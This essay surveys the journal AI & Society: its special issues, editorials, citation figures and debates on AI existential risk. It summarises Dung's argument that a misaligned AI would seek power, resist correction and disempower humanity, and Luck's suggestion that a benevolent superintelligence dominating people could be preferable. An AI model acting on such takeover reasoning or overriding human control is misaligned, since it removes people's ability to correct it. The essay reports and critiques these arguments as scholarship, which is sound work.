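The 2023 issue *Urban AI* dealt with the role of AI in "smart cities", which use sensors and data networks to run services such as transport. Its guest editors, Aale Luusua, Johanna Ylipulli, Alessandro Aurigi and Foth, brought in people from architecture, urban design and urban informatics, the study of digital technology in city life. The theme extended the journal's old question to cities. A traffic system that learns from sensors can leave out what residents know about their streets, much as a programmer's instructions could leave out what the turner knew about the metal. But unlike the turner, residents do not operate the system and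 may not even know it is there, so asking the operator is not enough, and a city has to find another way to give residents a say.

*AI & Society*'s list of calls for papers includes a more recent one from Veljko Dubljević, George List, William Bauer and Munindar Singh, with abstracts due in January 2025 and manuscripts in August. All four work at North Carolina State University, Dubljević and Bauer in philosophy, List in transport engineering and Singh in computer science. This mix suits a subject such as self-driving cars, where an engineer understands how traffic behaves and a philosopher can question which values should guide the car. Dubljević had already co-written an article for the journal on moral judgement in realistic traffic, which looked beyond the "trolley problem", the standard puzzle about whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable crash.

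Dubljević went from author to guest editor, and Foth had gone from author to guest editor to associate editor. Gill built the founding boards from people he met at conferences and through introductions, and the journal now seems to find some of its editors through special issues. Not all guest editors are newcomers, however. Satinder Gill, the managing editor, was a guest editor on at least two of the calls in the list, one of them with Miriam Akkermann and Chrysi Nanou, who both work in music. According to the University of Cambridge's *Satinder Gill*, her own research covers rhythm in speech, gesture and music, so that issue probably grew from an interest the editors already had.

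### Gill's editorials

Gill's editorials are usually long and go through the issue article by article, beginning and ending with the founding ideas. *Ethics of engagement* (2020) summarises 29 articles in eleven pages, on subjects ranging from robots that supervise exams to tweets in which people call themselves "blessed by the algorithm". Gill puts the philosopher Jeff Malpas last, so Malpas's argument reads like the conclusion of the whole issue. Malpas argues that judgement cannot be reduced to calculation, because the available evidence always supports more than one way of judging. He warns that automated decisions seem to offer judgement without anyone being responsible for it, which is close to what Weizenbaum argued in 1976.

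The method helps readers approach a very mixed collection and helps new authors understand what tradition they have joined. It works poorly for articles outside that tradition. One of the 29 articles is about using AI to produce toxins from marine algae, and Gill can do little except describe it. He rarely disagrees with anyone, and he paraphrases so closely that it can be hard to tell his opinion from the author's.

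Gill sometimes applies the journal's founding vocabulary too broadly. In *Artificial super intelligence*, Gill (2016) finds a "symbiotic interface between technology and society" in articles on make-believe, robots, and whether people live in a computer simulation. In the same editorial, he reports without objection another writer's example of true symbiosis, a fighter pilot whose helmet is linked to the aircraft's sensors. This example is an odd choice for a journal that traces its origins to the Lucas Plan, which was meant to free a company from military orders.

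*A tribute to Richard Ennals* (2025) opens with Gill recalling Ennals's remark that people in the 1980s sometimes defined AI as whatever parts of computer science were not yet working properly. Ennals thought the mood had since changed from exploration to exploitation, as companies sold the results to billions of people who had little idea how they worked. Gill uses this to introduce the new articles. The argument in one is that talk about AI is fixing the definition of a human being too firmly. In another, it is that algorithms represent people as bundles of predictive properties and ignore the life story that makes someone the same person over time, which recalls Cooley's complaint about turning experience into data.

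This time Gill discusses nine of the issue's roughly 75 articles, so most now go without an introduction. In one of the nine, Morgan Luck suggests that being dominated by a friendly superintelligent AI might not be so bad if it tried to give people as much freedom as possible. This bears on the question of who gives the orders, which Cooley had spent decades asking. Gill sets out Luck's argument fairly but doesn't respond to it.

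## The journal's standing in technology studies, AI ethics and AI safety, 1988 to 2026

By its second volume the journal was printing work from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society, science and technology shape one another. In 1988 Brian Bloomfield wrote there about expert systems from the viewpoint of the sociology of science, which studies how researchers collectively come to accept something as knowledge. From that viewpoint, a programmer cannot just extract rules from one expert, because what counts as expertise depends on a group of colleagues. The article reached some of the people writing such programs. At least two later works on building expert systems cite it, and one of them blamed practical failures on too formal an approach to design.

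The article by Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett from the same year, which has the six-level scale for judging factories, uses "social shaping" in its title. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman had already used the phrase for a 1985 collection that became a standard text in STS. Rauner and colleagues cite German and British research on work and manufacturing, Harry Braverman's account of deskilling, and Winograd and Fernando Flores on computers and design, but not that collection. They seem to have reached much the same view through research on factory work. The main follow-up to the article was their own book, *Crossing the Border*.

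Liam Bannon's "A pilgrim's progress" (1990) described a move from cognitive science, which then usually treated the mind as an information processor, to cooperative design with future users. It appeared alongside articles on interactive fiction and on computerisation as cultural change. Bannon did most to develop the argument, in the later survey of human-centred computing that omitted Gill.

### What the citation figures measure

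The journal's citation figures are high for a journal of this kind, though the different measures are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Impact factor | 3.0 (2022), 2.9 (2023) | One year's citations to the previous two years' articles, per article |
| CiteScore | 10.9 (2025) | Four years' citations to documents from the same four years, per document |
| SJR | 1.504 (2025) | Citations per document, with more weight for those from prestigious journals |
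| SNIP | 2.718 (2025) | Citations per document, adjusted for how much the field cites |

The three figures for 2025 are from Scopus, as listed on TU Dresden's *AI & society* page. The 2023 impact factor is from a copy of the publisher's page, which also lists the journal in Clarivate's Emerging Sources Citation Index. Journals in that index first received impact factors for 2022, so the 3.0 was probably the journal's first.

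CiteScore and the impact factor use different databases and periods, so a CiteScore of 10.9 does not mean that the journal became almost four times as influential after 2023. The Scopus figures have risen, though. The *AI & Society* page of AIS, a Chinese conference service, lists an earlier CiteScore of 9.8, with an SJR of 1.208 and a SNIP of 2.364. The impact factor has probably risen too, since Journal Metrics' *Ai & Society* (2026) applies a similar two-year formula to OpenAlex, an open database of research, and gets 4.4.

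The journal's citation average does not seem to depend on a few famous articles. According to Journal Metrics, half of the works the journal published from 2021 to 2024 were among the most cited 10% for their type, year and subfield. The median work had about four times the expected number of citations.

The weak point is the comparison group. OpenAlex puts many of the journal's papers under "Safety Research", a category that also covers accidents at work and has no special connection with AI safety. AI has been a fashionable subject since 2022, so papers about it will look very successful next to papers on workplace accidents. Journal Metrics even ranks the journal 147th out of 1,171 in neuroscience. QUT's report that the journal is in the top 10% of its discipline is plausible, but the result depends on the discipline chosen.

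The same profile groups the journal with *Ethics and Information Technology*, *Big Data & Society*, the *Journal of Responsible Technology* and *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. OpenAlex classes 499 of the 1,022 works from 2021 to 2024 under the ethics and social impacts of AI, 65 under cybernetics and technology in society, and 19 under art, technology and culture. By subject, it is now mainly a journal of AI ethics, and STS is one of several smaller subjects it covers.

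It also has strong competition. *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal that began in 2021, had 2.1 million downloads in 2025, while *AI & Society* had about 1.55 million in 2023. The years differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the journals, but *AI and Ethics* found a large readership without a founding network from the 1980s.

### Existential risk enters the editorials

Gill wrote about existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, well before most of this growth. In *Transformative engagement*, his 2016 editorial in AI & Society, he calls the journal "mindful of the existential risk posed by AI technologies" and mentions growing concern that people could lose control of intelligent machines. The passage on control closely follows the brief of a panel he cites, which the main American association for AI research set up in 2008. Most of the panel's members were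 sceptical about the kind of intelligence explosion Chalmers describes.

Gill's contribution is to link the danger to the journal's founding contrast between judgement and calculation. He writes that the choices ahead depend on whether people design "machines with purpose or machines for calculation". He means a human purpose, as in the Brighton theatre project. AI safety researchers, who work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, would probably find this incomplete, because a designer can start from an excellent purpose and still build a machine that pursues something else.

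The journal's scope statement is vaguer. The older version on the publisher's page and the current one on Paperity's *AI & SOCIETY* page both mention existential risk, but the examples in that sentence are biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience. Neither version commits the journal to a position on AI.

### Dung's argument for human disempowerment

The fullest case for extreme risk in the journal is by the philosopher Leonard Dung. FAU's *AI and Society*, a German university's list of its researchers' articles in the journal, dates it to 2024. Dung thought that earlier warnings had mostly come without systematic arguments, which gave critics nothing definite to attack. The article therefore sets out every step:

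- By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower it.
- If humanity can build such AI, somebody will.
- If somebody does, at least one such system will be misaligned, meaning that it will not try to do what its designers want.
- At least one of the misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity.
- If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Permanent disempowerment means people can never again determine their own future. Dung compares it to the position of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals they cannot influence, but thinks extinction is its most likely form.

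The conclusion follows if all the steps are true, so the argument can also be used to estimate a probability. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and accepts the last as certain should put the risk at 41% or more. At 50% for each of those four, the figure falls to about 6%. These are lower limits, because disaster could also happen in another way, such as a group using obedient AI to seize power.

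The last step is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first step, which has to establish that a machine would defeat every attempt to stop it. Dung argues that superiority in a few powerful areas, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy, might be enough for this, especially for systems that run in very many copies and never tire.

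Dung bases the date on scaling, the finding that language models improve as developers give them more data, computing power and internal parameters. He cites a projection that the computing available for the largest models could grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. He acknowledges that a major war could halt technical progress and that scaling might reach a limit. Rapid progress since 2024 has made an early limit look less likely, though it does not prove that AI could overpower everyone.

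Dung argues that somebody will build such a system because of money, military rivalry and the spread of technology. Computing gets cheaper and new methods leak out, so many groups may later be able to do what one laboratory can do today. Dung then argues that every builder must get alignment right at the first attempt, because a system that has taken control will not let anyone correct it.

That is a serious point. More builders make it more likely that one system will be misaligned, but they may also leave that system surrounded by other powerful machines whose owners want to stop it. It would then not be capable at all under Dung's strict definition. Dung considers the hope that aligned AI could protect people and replies that this would require several favourable conditions, including a responsible first builder. That is true if one system gets far ahead, but the first builder matters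 less if several develop together.

The most disputed step is the claim that a misaligned machine would seek power. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. In the standard example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips makes more of them if it has resources and nobody can switch it off. Dung raises the objection that human minds don't work this way. People have many competing drives, and some people dislike being in charge, and the same might be true of an AI.

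Dung replies that current training methods seem to produce something neater. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a program for good results, and Dung suggests that the reward determines the program's final goal. But this is hard to square with the earlier case for misalignment, which cites programs that learned a different goal from the one their developers had rewarded. If training often fails to instil the intended goal, it may also fail to produce a program that pursues any goal single-mindedly. Dung could correctly answer that a messy mind with great power is still dangerous, but the argument would then give much less reason to expect a deliberate takeover. Dung grants that this is very uncertain.

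Two specialist papers, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), cite the article along with another from the journal, "Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe". Language agents are programs that use a language model to plan and keep their goals in ordinary sentences, which may be easier for people to check than goals encoded in a network's numbers. The journal has therefore published an argument that AI threatens catastrophe as well as one that language agents make it less likely.

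*AI & Society* did not, however, publish the papers that framed the debate. Dung takes the concept of instrumental convergence from Nick Bostrom's 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*, which also published Iason Gabriel's much-cited paper on AI, values and alignment in 2020.

### Governments and auditors

Dung's claim that somebody will build dangerous AI is partly about politics, which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) examine in much more detail in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They classify forms of governance by who acts and whether they act while a technology is being developed, as it spreads, or once people are using it. They argue that rules made by companies and professions help, but fail when the reward for a risky act outweighs the disapproval. National standards come under pressure when countries are racing each other.

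That leaves four options for controlling states' military use of AI. States could agree to stop the technology spreading and set norms for its use, as they did for nuclear weapons. They could limit development and inspect one another. They could give the most advanced AI to a single international body, an idea that many thinkers favoured for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Or one power could get so far ahead that it dominates the rest.

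Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent only for non-proliferation. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Inspection is a particular problem for AI. An inspector can count a country's shells without making them less useful, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy, so revealing them to an inspector may make them useless. An international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could require states to give up some sovereignty.

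Emery-Xu and colleagues are less fatalistic than Dung. Software and data are easy to copy, but the supply chain for AI has chokepoints, and production may become concentrated in a few firms, which would give governments something to control. Dung expects cheaper hardware to put powerful AI within reach of many groups. The outcome depends largely on which process is faster, and that could change over time. A chokepoint might delay the spread of powerful AI by a decade or two without preventing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to choose among non-proliferation, verification and monopoly, and look for steps that would be useful under all three.

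*The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, an article on Paperity's list, accepts that audits can help people manage present harms and some future risks, but argues that current efforts to write audit standards are inadequate and can make matters worse. It proposes a standing board to keep the standards up to date. The proposal makes sense because a fixed checklist for AI would soon be obsolete, but a board would still need access to the companies' systems and some power to act on what auditors found.

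### A friendly master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow argues that even if researchers solved alignment, a kindly superintelligence would leave people unfree. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom means having no master at all. On this view, people would have a master even if the AI always chose to be kind, because it could interfere at any time and they could not remove it.

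Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow by applying the same argument to God. Many philosophers conceive of God as more powerful than any AI, and nobody can vote God out. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck looks for a relevant difference in God's goodness, in whether God would consult people first, and in whether a being that cannot want to do harm is still an agent, but finds none. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore give up part of Sparrow's case. Luck suggests giving up the idea that people should want complete freedom.

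Luck's main example is a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that could never oppose human interests would let this happen, while one that dominated people could stop it. Luck prefers the second AI and compares it to a parent who leaves a child as free as possible but steps in to prevent real harm.

The example shows that absolute freedom from interference is not worth every sacrifice. But the AI's judgement is right by stipulation, and the republican objection has always been about what happens when nobody can correct a master who is wrong. People also have to decide whether to build such an AI, a choice they do not face with God. Luck concedes most of this, and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right sort of agent.

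*There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024), a two-page reply in the journal, directly attacks Luck's approach, calling it highly problematic if people understand how the AI works and even more so if they do not. The journal has thus carried an argument, an answer and a reply to that answer.

### Two groups that seldom meet

The writers in the exchange over Sparrow's argument all thought superintelligence worth debating, but many of the journal's contributors think it is the wrong place to start. *A sociotechnological-system approach to AI ethics* objects that discussions of autonomous systems and AI safety often overlook the human input AI depends on. It proposes treating AI as a system of people and artefacts, which is close to how Cooley thought about the lathe.

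This could be a good objection to Dung. If AI cannot run without people to supply its power, chips and repairs, those people can refuse, and a takeover becomes much harder. But the dependence may not last, and Dung has in mind systems that no longer need human labour. The strength of the objection depends on which kinds of human input AI will still need, for how long, and whether the people providing it could act together in time. Dung ended by inviting sceptics to name the step they reject. The sociotechnical writers could challenge the first step, but they mostly describe the problem differently instead.

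The subject is not marginal in the journal either. At least five of the 42 pieces in its 2024 list have titles about alignment, the control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. One is on criminal law as a defence against existential risk, and another is a postcolonial critique of military thinking about AGI.

Other journals have addressed the disagreement more directly. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, reconstructs and tests three common sceptical arguments, including the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from other problems. In *AI going rogue?*, a review in *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. Either paper would have suited *AI & Society*, whose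 founding boards included both Dreyfus and Bundy.

### Gill's own influence

Few people cite Gill's own writing. Crossref, a registry of references between scholarly works, lists about 14 citations of the long opening chapter of *Human Machine Symbiosis* and 12 of Gill's 1996 article on the British human-centred movement. Crossref misses some citations, especially in older books, but even several times as many would be a modest total for the main statements of a programme.

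The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed the idea of human-machine symbiosis in his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", though some later writers credit it to Gill. Like Gill, Licklider wanted people to set the goals and machines to do the routine work, and Gill and Cooley added the politics of the workplace.

The current term "human-centred AI" probably owes little to Gill directly. Ben Shneiderman, its best-known advocate, spent decades in American research on human–computer interaction, where keeping the user in control was already a principle, and that background is enough to explain the similarity. The two traditions did meet in the journal, in Thomas Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer's 2022 article "Keeping the organization in the loop", which is on FAU's list. Herrmann and Pfeiffer use cases from the maintenance of industrial machinery to argue that it is not enough for one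 worker to oversee an AI, and that the whole organisation has to adapt how it makes decisions and responds to change. The ESPRIT factories had faced much the same problem thirty years earlier.

The journal's reach is now much greater than its editor's, in large part because of its size. OpenAlex lists 65 works in the journal for 2019, 333 for 2024 and 647 for 2025. Journal Metrics warns authors that journals growing this fast can change in scope and editorial standards. Rising citations do not rule out such changes, because people can use articles that do not belong together in one journal.

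There is some evidence that the journal's original focus has been diluted. Recent articles include a survey of 221 trainee teachers in Turkey about their anxiety over AI, and another of 216 Australian ChatGPT users about what leads people to accept it for health care. Both are reasonable topics, but researchers who study acceptance usually take the product as given and ask what would make people use it, while the Lucas stewards asked people what they needed and then designed the product. A journal that publishes a lot of acceptance research has moved some way from its founders' approach, even if every article mentions human values.

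A small journal devoted to human-centred manufacturing might have disappeared along with the European programmes that paid for the research. The larger journal that AI & Society became still publishes work on its early questions, though often in different terms. One recent article interprets deep learning through *metis*, a Greek word for practical cunning that is close to tacit knowledge. A 2024 column argues for including children in the development of AI, as Gill's theatre project tried to do in 1981.
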